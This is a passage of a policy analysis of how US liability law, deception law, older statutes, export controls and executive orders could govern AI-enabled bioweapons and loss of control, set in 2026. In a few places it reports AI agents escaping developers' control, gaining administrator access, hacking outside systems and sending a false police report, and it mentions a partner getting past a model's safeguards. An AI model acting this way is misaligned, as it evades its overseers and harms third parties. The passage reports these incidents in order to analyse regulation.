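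Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should play the main role because it directly addresses the core problem that developers impose risks on other people. Weil has the better argument for harms a company can pay for, but for the largest harms the argument depends on frequent near misses, much larger punitive awards than courts now allow, and insurers that can cover very large losses.

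### Broken safety promises

Deception law avoids some of these difficulties. A false claim about safety breaks the law as soon as the company makes it, so an agency doesn't have to wait for an injury or estimate the chance of one. If a developer falsely says it tests every model for the ability to help with biological weapons, the FTC could in principle sue before anyone misuses a model. The claim must matter to customers, but the FTC generally presumes that explicit claims do.

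The FTC had already warned AI companies to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", in a notice quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. The notice was about customers' data, but the same legal theory would apply to commitments about safety testing. That theory also suits the agency's current leaders, who were still focused on concrete misrepresentations in August 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

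The FTC had investigated but not sued by early December 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency opened an inquiry in the summer and sent civil subpoenas to both companies in October. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency was comparing the companies' promises with their conduct. Curi's source also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify.

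Earlier state suits against OpenAI dealt mainly with ChatGPT's dangers to its users, but California's, filed on November 16, focuses on what the company said about controlling its unreleased models. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The suit is the clearest case so far of a public enforcer suing a developer over a broken promise about loss of control.

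No court had ruled on the allegations by early December. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

The suit also came four months after the attack. State officials had little way of knowing that the promises were false until something went wrong. They allege that OpenAI has since answered their subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. An agency with the power to inspect could have checked the promises earlier.

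A developer can also avoid such a case by promising less, or by admitting the danger, as the honest developer in the earlier example did. If regulators punish only broken promises, the company with the most detailed safety policy takes the greatest legal risk. Laws like California's, which require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, make it harder to promise nothing, but they do not rule out a weak framework.

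### Was the danger still speculative?

In May 2025, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee could reasonably call the risks of frontier models speculative. By the end of 2026, small-scale loss of control was no longer speculative. OpenAI admitted to the California Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one attack, a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to the company's critical systems.

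The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs collects press reports of other incidents, some involving Anthropic's models. AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote count data.

These incidents did little known damage. Porcaro wants the law to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, but called the data taken in the OpenAI hacks "fairly benign", since it consisted of answers to a test of hacking skill. Nobody died, and people regained control. None of the listed incidents involved a biological weapon, so the evidence for that danger still came mainly from tests and expert judgment.

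Mass harm from AI therefore remained speculative in that nobody had seen it happen, but calling it "remote" is harder to defend. A company that loses control of its agents 80 times does not have a reliable way of keeping control, and the damage may have been small partly because of luck. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies selling shares list every danger they can think of to avoid being sued over one they left out.

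The incidents also provided the near misses that Weil's proposal depends on, at least for loss of control. Hugging Face was injured and could sue, but under current law it could expect to recover roughly its own losses, which are tiny compared with the harm people fear from rogue agents.

### The case for waiting

Some economists and lawyers think regulators should act only on harm they can demonstrate. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, written for the White House science office, gives a careful version of this view. It argues that AI has so many uses, and its future is so uncertain, that early rules are likely to ban useful things and miss harmful ones. Bad rules also keep the force of law, unlike bad products, which disappear when customers reject them. Regulators who wait can still write a better rule once they have evidence.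 In the meantime, the FTC and the EEOC would police "demonstrated harms" under existing law, and Congress would stop states from regulating how companies design and train models.

This argument works well for lending and hiring tools, because their mistakes show up in data and an agency can usually correct them or compensate the victims. But it requires an agency willing to act, and the EEOC was no longer willing to act on disparate impact.

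The argument for waiting is much weaker for catastrophe. Waiting is valuable because it lets people use what they learn, and some mistakes would leave them little chance to do so. In the meantime, each release without the precaution also costs society $5 billion in expected harm in the illustrative example.

The International Center for Law & Economics offers commercial spaceflight as its model. A 2004 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules for passengers until it had more experience, unless a serious incident occurred. Passengers had to accept the risks in writing. But the agency kept licensing launches and enforcing safety standards to protect everyone else, so regulation covered people on the ground before any accident. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe are like the people on the ground because they have not agreed to the risk.

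The exception for serious incidents also had little effect. A test pilot died when a Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke apart in 2014, and the next year Congress extended the ban on passenger safety rules to 2023.

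## Which older US laws partly reach AI-enabled bioweapons and loss of control?

Congress would not need a new law to regulate frontier models before a disaster if an old one already gave some agency the power. In LawAI's July 2024 memorandum on existing authorities, five researchers asked whether such a law exists, and their short answer was "no". They were looking for legal support for "AI Oversight", by which they meant a federal system to track and license AI hardware, the training of frontier models, and the release of those models.

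The researchers' long answer ranked eleven groups of laws, from most to least useful and realistic. They deliberately included far-fetched candidates and roughly estimated how likely the government was to use each one. They predicted how only a few would fare in court, because the outcome would depend on how the government used the law. Because they searched so broadly, their negative answer is fairly convincing.

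The Center for American Progress's survey of older laws, from the same summer, sounds much more hopeful than LawAI's analysis. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, published in Tech Policy Press, the think tank and its partner, Governing for Impact, argue that regulators have not used key tools. But they were looking for ways to reduce AI risks of every kind, while LawAI was asking whether anyone could license a frontier model.

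| Rank | Authority | Chance of use for oversight, as estimated in 2024 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act | In use; more use reasonably likely | Reporting duty ended in 2025; Pentagon threatened a developer in 2026 |
| 2 | Export controls | In use; more use likely | Commerce held back frontier models in June 2026 |
| 3 | Emergency powers over foreign transactions | In use; more use possible | Supreme Court struck down tariffs based on them |
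| 3 | Emergency powers over communications devices | Unlikely | No known use on AI |
| 4 | Conditions on federal funding | Reasonably likely | Pentagon used contracts to demand fewer limits on AI |
| 5 | FTC consumer protection | Unlikely for licensing, possible for tracking | Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 6 | Foreign investment review | Unlikely to be used directly | No known use to license models |
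| 7 | Atomic Energy Act | Somewhat unlikely | No known use to license models |
| 8 | Copyright | Unlikely to be used directly | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, but no halt to training |
| 9 | Antitrust | Unlikely to be used directly | No known use to license models |
| 10 | Biological and chemical weapons bans | Unlikely | No known suit against a developer |
| 11 | Federal Select Agent Program | Unlikely | No known use on models |

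The estimates held up well, especially the one for export controls. Oddly, the laws written to stop biological weapons ranked last.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. Attempts and threats are crimes too, so prosecutors can act before an attack. LawAI cites the case of a man convicted after he tried to buy ricin from an undercover FBI agent. The government can also ask a court for an injunction against the banned conduct.

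If someone uses a chatbot's instructions to grow anthrax for an attack, that person is clearly guilty, but the chatbot's developer almost certainly is not, because the offense requires acting "knowingly". The honest developer in the earlier example knows that its model could help somebody make a pathogen, but not who or when. In 2023 the Supreme Court considered a similar question in a civil suit over an Islamic State attack, and held unanimously that Twitter, Facebook and Google had not knowingly assisted the attack just by running services they knew the group used. A developer would be in a much worse position if its staff saw a particular user planning an attack and let the chatbot keep answering that user's questions.

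The 1989 Act bans helping "a foreign state or any organization" but does not mention helping a lone individual, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the general law on accomplices, which is usually stricter about intent. The equivalent chemical weapons law more broadly forbids assisting any person "in any way" and lets the government seek an injunction against preparations. But the Supreme Court read that law narrowly in 2014, when it threw out the conviction of a woman who had spread chemicals to injure her husband's lover and had caused a minor thumb burn.

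Another federal law does cover instructions. Since 1999 it has been a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student intends one. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of strangers would rarely meet either condition.

LawAI considered whether the government could sue to stop the release of a dangerous model on the theory that the release would count as knowing assistance. No one had used either weapons law that way. Even if a judge agreed, the government would have to bring a new suit for each model, and no agency had staff or rules for deciding which models to sue over.

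### Select agents and synthetic DNA

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the pathogens themselves. Congress created it in its current form in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Agriculture list dangerous agents and toxins and control who may possess, use or transfer them. A laboratory must register before it works with a listed pathogen, and its staff must pass a security check. Frontier AI lacks this kind of prior regulation. The program binds people who handle pathogens, so a developer does not have to register a model that only describes them.

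The 2002 law also requires HHS to set up "safeguard and security measures to prevent access" to listed agents by terrorists and other criminals. In a sense, a model that explains how to build a listed virus gives access to it. But HHS had read its power much more narrowly, and LawAI expected courts to strike down a licensing system based on that phrase alone. LawAI also thought HHS might be able to oversee specialized models for gene editing and drug discovery, but lacked the money and expertise to regulate frontier models in general.

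A more natural use of the phrase would be to regulate companies that make DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company assembles the molecule and mails it. A company that screens orders first compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Braden Leach, a legal scholar, argued in 2023 that HHS could already make this screening compulsory.

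The government instead attached conditions to its research funding. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the White House science office to write a screening framework, which the office published in April 2024. Under the framework, scientists with federal research funding would have to buy from companies that screened their orders. It therefore bound those buyers and put only indirect pressure on sellers. A private buyer without a federal grant could still use a company that did not screen.

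President Trump told the science office in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new framework. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for stricter customer screening and real enforcement, again through federal funding. Bills in Congress would go further by binding sellers. A 2023 bill would have required HHS to write mandatory rules, but it did not pass. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced another bill, which would have the Commerce Department write the rules.

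None of these measures would bind an AI developer, but that may not matter much for some attacks. An attacker who wants to build a virus from scratch needs the DNA, and screening DNA orders works the same way whether the attacker got help from an American chatbot, a Chinese model running on a laptop, or a textbook. Screening is much weaker if the attacker can buy from a company abroad that doesn't screen orders, owns a machine that makes DNA, or already has the pathogen. AI could also help design a harmful sequence that screening might miss because it does not closely resemble anything in the database.

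### Powers that could be borrowed for loss of control

Biological weapons have their own statutes, but no federal statute mentions loss of control of an AI system. An official who wanted to prevent loss of control would have to use a power granted by a law about something else.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the government, once the president has proclaimed a war or national emergency, close or take over any device that emits radio waves in a certain range and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress was concerned that enemy aircraft might navigate by American transmitters. A modern computer with a wireless connection arguably fits the description, so LawAI considered whether a president could use the section to shut down a data center.

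In a loss of control, an order under the Communications Act to shut down radio devices would be the right kind of order, because it would turn off the machines. But many servers in data centers send their data through optical fiber and might not count as radio devices. The power also requires an emergency, so it would come late, and it would not reach copies of a model running abroad. Lawfare dismissed both the Communications Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law on foreign transactions, as a basis for government review of new models. In July 2026, members of the House proposed creating an off switch, so they evidently did not think the government already had a reliable one.

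The government has more practical influence as a customer. The president can attach conditions to federal contracts if those conditions are reasonably connected to economical and efficient purchasing. Contracts for refrigerators, for example, require suppliers to track chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A similar clause could bar an AI contractor from releasing a powerful model before outside experts had tested it, and even from doing business with developers that refused such tests.

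LawAI thought that courts would probably uphold safety conditions in AI contracts, but that may be too optimistic. When President Biden used the same purchasing law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, three federal appeals courts ruled against the requirement and a fourth upheld it. A developer could also escape the conditions by giving up its federal contracts.

The government can also use its buying power to remove a developer's restrictions, not only to add to them. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

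The Atomic Energy Act gives the government the strongest power over information. It restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and the attorney general can ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, even though the writer had used public sources. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

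A frontier model might work out restricted nuclear data from public sources too. The Energy Department could in theory declare that models without certain safeguards are likely to do so, and require a permit for them. LawAI thought this somewhat unlikely because courts applying the First Amendment strongly disfavor banning speech in advance, and because the government would need to show that the developer had reason to expect harm to the United States. The Act also covers only nuclear weapons. Biology has no equivalent rule, and scientists freely publish the genomes of dangerous viruses.

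### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

The federal government once tried to create a standing duty for frontier developers. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. That last example came closer to naming loss of control than any federal statute did.

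Since nobody could measure those dangers reliably, the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce set its own thresholds:

- A model was covered if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations.
- A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was covered at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth as many.
- A cluster of closely linked computers in one data center was covered if it could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, it would reach the general threshold for models in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

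The general threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, since probably no existing model exceeded it when Biden signed the order. Developers had to tell Commerce about their model training and how they protected it, who held the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), and how the models had done in safety tests. Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

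The order relied on an existing power, Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise". Commerce had started using the section on AI developers by late January 2024, according to LawAI, but published almost no details. In September it proposed a formal rule requiring quarterly reports from companies that had passed the general training threshold or the cluster threshold, or planned to do so within six months. Commerce expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

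Critics had argued that the Defense Production Act was meant to increase production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI found both objections weak because Section 705 does not require an emergency and safety tests are an ordinary part of making a sophisticated product. A better objection is that a permanent duty to report was new, since the government had mainly used the section for one-time surveys of industries, including one of AI in 1994. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he complained that even peacetime surveys intruded on business owners.

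Even with a finished rule, the government would only have learned about a danger. Section 705 would not have let Commerce order a company to delay a model that failed its safety tests. The maximum fine for refusing to answer was $10,000, although a person could also go to prison for up to a year.

### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

A president could bring back the reporting duty only while the Defense Production Act was in force, and most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed from the end of September 2025 into November, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later, in December's defense bill, to September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the Senate's text for a stopgap spending act, extends it again to December 11. GovCon Wire's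 *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap act became law in early September.

The power to demand information under Section 705 was therefore days from expiring in early December 2026. Section 708 is one of the few sections of the Act that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so it would remain in force after Section 705 expired if Congress took no further action. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president approves, so developers could use it to share safety research or agree to pause together.

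The DPA Modernization Act would renew the expiring sections until September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Hill proposed adding a simple five-year extension to the annual defense bill.

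The modernization bill would also narrow Title I, the strongest part of the Act. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, force a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials and services. In theory, the government could use it to give scarce AI chips only to developers that met safety requirements. LawAI called this use unprecedentedly aggressive because no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Under the bill, a president could invoke Title I only in a declared emergency or disaster, which would make it harder to use as a precaution.

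On February 24, 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, and distinguishes two things he might have demanded. One was Claude without the limits in the contract. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording somewhat favors that argument. The other was a version of Claude retrained to remove its safety restrictions. That looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government make a company create one.

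According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by Friday and instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government, so no court had to decide. The episode shows the risk of relying on Title I for AI safety. Title I's wording allows a president to demand whatever "national defense" seems to require, which can include fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon wanted in 2026.

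### Why courts distrust new uses of old laws

Two Supreme Court doctrines make it risky to apply an old statute to a new technology. One is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. The Court is especially suspicious when an agency claims to find a sweeping new power in an old law, or when Congress has considered giving the agency that power but hasn't.

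A 2021 case shows how the doctrine might apply to HHS and AI. During the pandemic, part of HHS banned many evictions under a 1944 law that allows measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. The law's examples included fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court rejected the idea that Congress had meant it to cover the rental market. If HHS tried to license AI models under the select agent law, developers would point out that the rest of the program concerns laboratories and vials. They could also argue that Congress would hardly need the bills proposing to license frontier models if HHS already had that power.

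*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) limits agencies on less momentous questions too. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Court ended that practice, though judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive and respect its expertise on facts. Commerce might therefore convince a court that a model gives useful advice on making a virus, but the court would decide for itself whether releasing the model amounts to "knowingly" assisting a weapons maker.

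These doctrines threaten some uses of old law more than others. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give officials discretion explicitly, and Section 705 lets the president collect information that is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion". A reporting rule for 15 companies is also a much smaller step than a licensing system. The Commerce Department could probably defend the reporting rule, but a licensing system would be very hard to defend under any of the laws discussed here.

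Claims of national security might help the government, because Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. But the government also defended President Trump's emergency tariffs on national security grounds, and the Court struck down most of them in early 2026. Rozenshtein regards that ruling as a use of the doctrine and expects it to weigh against aggressive demands under the Defense Production Act.

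A legally doubtful power can still get a developer to comply if nobody challenges it. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made Anthropic give in. Suing the government is slow, and a developer may prefer to keep its contracts and officials' goodwill.

The table below applies the four-part test to the main laws discussed here and to the revoked reporting duty. None gives an agency all four parts for either AI-enabled bioweapons or loss of control.

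| Authority | Harm covered | Parties bound | When the government can act | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban | Making or holding pathogens as weapons | Anyone who does so or knowingly helps | From the first attempt or threat | Prosecute or seek an injunction |
| Select Agent Program | Misuse of listed pathogens | Laboratories and people that handle them | Before they obtain the pathogen | Require registration and security |
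| DNA screening framework of 2024 (replacement overdue) | Purchase of dangerous DNA | Buyers with federal research funding | Before the purchase | Withhold funding |
| Defense Production Act, Section 705 | Threats to national defense | Any company with relevant information | At any time | Demand information |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Unmet needs of national defense | Companies able to supply them | When the president finds it necessary | Set priorities, compel contracts, allocate supplies |
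| Communications Act, Section 606(c) | War or national emergency | Owners of certain radio-emitting devices | After a proclamation | Close or take over the devices |
| Federal contract conditions | Whatever the contract covers | Contractors | Before and during the contract | Enforce the terms or cancel |
| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosure of nuclear weapons data | Anyone who has the data | Before disclosure | Require permits or seek an injunction |
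| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Bioweapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Developers and cluster owners above the thresholds | Before and during training | Demand reports |

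## How did the US government come to hold back frontier models in 2026 without a new law?

In 2024, LawAI's researchers thought the government was likely to make more use of export controls to oversee AI. It did so on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use the company's two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for every customer worldwide. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

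### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 was a response to fears about hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company kept it from wide release. The White House planned a 90-day window for testing the cybersecurity risks of such models. Trump scrapped that plan after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The order he signed allows a 30-day window instead.

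The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lays out a review with four steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
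3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defenses before others get it.

The government cannot refuse a release at any step. The agencies had until August 1 to work out the details, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Lawyers at Skadden found no penalty for staying out. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that a company that stays out might have more trouble winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner itself.

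The review concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, but was poor at breaking into computers, would not be a covered frontier model.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos technology with added cybersecurity safeguards, on June 9. The company had tested the model with the government and received approval to deploy it, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

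Another company then told officials that it had bypassed the safeguards. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that, according to an administration official, the government tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It covered Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 and applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff in the United States.

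Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. A willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 can bring up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than the $10,000 fine for ignoring a reporting demand under the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic could not cut off only the users covered by the letter. The R Street Institute points out that customers do not state their nationality when they register for an AI service and can easily disguise their location. By midnight the company had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

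### Which law did Lutnick use?

Under the 2018 Act, the Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the regulations. The bureau has to establish three things to control a model under these regulations.

The model, or something in it, has to be an item that the regulations cover. One category they cover is "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

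There also has to be an export, which can mean shipping an item abroad or releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The regulations treat such a release as an export to that person's home country, so if a German engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office can copy the weights of a controlled model, the company has, in law, exported them to Germany. This rule about releases does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

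Finally, the export must require a license. The bureau usually imposes that requirement by publishing a rule. It can also send an is-informed letter, which applies the requirement to one company immediately and without public comment. The bureau had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Commerce did not publish the letter to Anthropic, so lawyers first had to guess at its basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested a power to stop exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. That guess was reasonable but wrong. Reuters saw a copy of the letter on June 15, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

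- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

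Each provision only partly fits the letter. The risk of foreign spies using a model built for hacking is plausible, and Mayer Brown accepts that it has some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order required a license for every foreign national, including ordinary Canadians.

The Act allows interim controls, such as informing a company that it needs a license, but these controls are for technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with public notice. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

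Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is-informed" letters did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about the regulation on military intelligence, but that does not explain how Commerce satisfied the separate process for emerging technologies.

### Is using a model an export?

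The hardest legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything when a foreign customer used Fable 5. The model ran on servers Anthropic controlled, and the customer received only its answers.

Commerce had long held that this kind of use is not an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that foreigners could use software on a remote server without a license as long as the company did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access, a power the bill's supporters presumably thought it lacked.

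In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers two narrower theories that might support the letter. One is that Commerce could control the model's weights, which fit the definition of technology best. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers. It might also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

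Commerce could instead control the model's dangerous answers. If the regulations cover software for cyberattacks, information needed to develop that software may count as technology, whether it comes from an engineer or from a model. This theory is more promising for the government, but it would justify blocking only those answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards had failed so badly that its filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers.

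The only earlier attempt to put AI models themselves under export control was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It mainly rationed advanced chips among countries, but it also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", and then stopped enforcing it. A year later, the department imposed a much broader restriction by private letter.

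Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave Commerce. Such a case is hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. If a judge did consider that argument, the bureau's own advisory opinions would be strong evidence against the order.

### How serious was the safeguard failure?

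David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the failure was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The administration official who spoke to Axios added that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

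Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The signers understood the technology well, though some presumably also wanted to keep using the models.

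Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to settle the dispute. Kessler told the House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, and said CAISI was responsible for assessing the risk, but he did not release an assessment.

The main weakness in the government's account is inconsistency. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is odd if those abilities were the danger. Officials had also been fighting Anthropic since February over its Pentagon contract. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to ban the company.

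Spite alone still doesn't explain the government's actions. In April, Anthropic itself had considered Mythos too dangerous to release widely. Two weeks after the letter, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, even though it had signed its own contract with the Pentagon.

### How the control ended, and GPT-5.6

On June 26, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

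The second letter did not mention Fable 5, the model that most customers had lost access to. S&P Global describes a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, which would put it around the end of June. Mayer Brown's account of June 30 mentions no exemption for Fable 5, so ordinary customers probably waited longer than the trusted partners.

Also on June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" for customers. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The request had delayed the full release by at least 12 days.

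There is no sign that Commerce sent OpenAI an is-informed letter, and it may not have needed to. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

That was awkward to say about a voluntary review, and unfair to Anthropic, because the path did not yet exist in June. When Lutnick sent his letter, the agencies still had seven weeks to design it, and Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI for testing before release.

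### The framework nobody could read

The administration finished the review framework in early August. Officials discussed it on August 4 with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish it, and only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

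There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test secret. A published test could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But these reasons do not explain why the public could not learn how long a review lasts, who decides, or whether a company can appeal.

The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release.

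### The accord of September 29

Over the summer, attention shifted from hackers using AI models to AI models hacking on their own, most notably when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Trump responded by inviting the companies' leaders to the White House. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

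The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking. They also agreed to outside evaluations and oversight by an independent board committee. These promises came closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the June order. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing them. Trump called the commitments "morally binding," praised the companies' "self-policing," and continued to oppose federal legislation.

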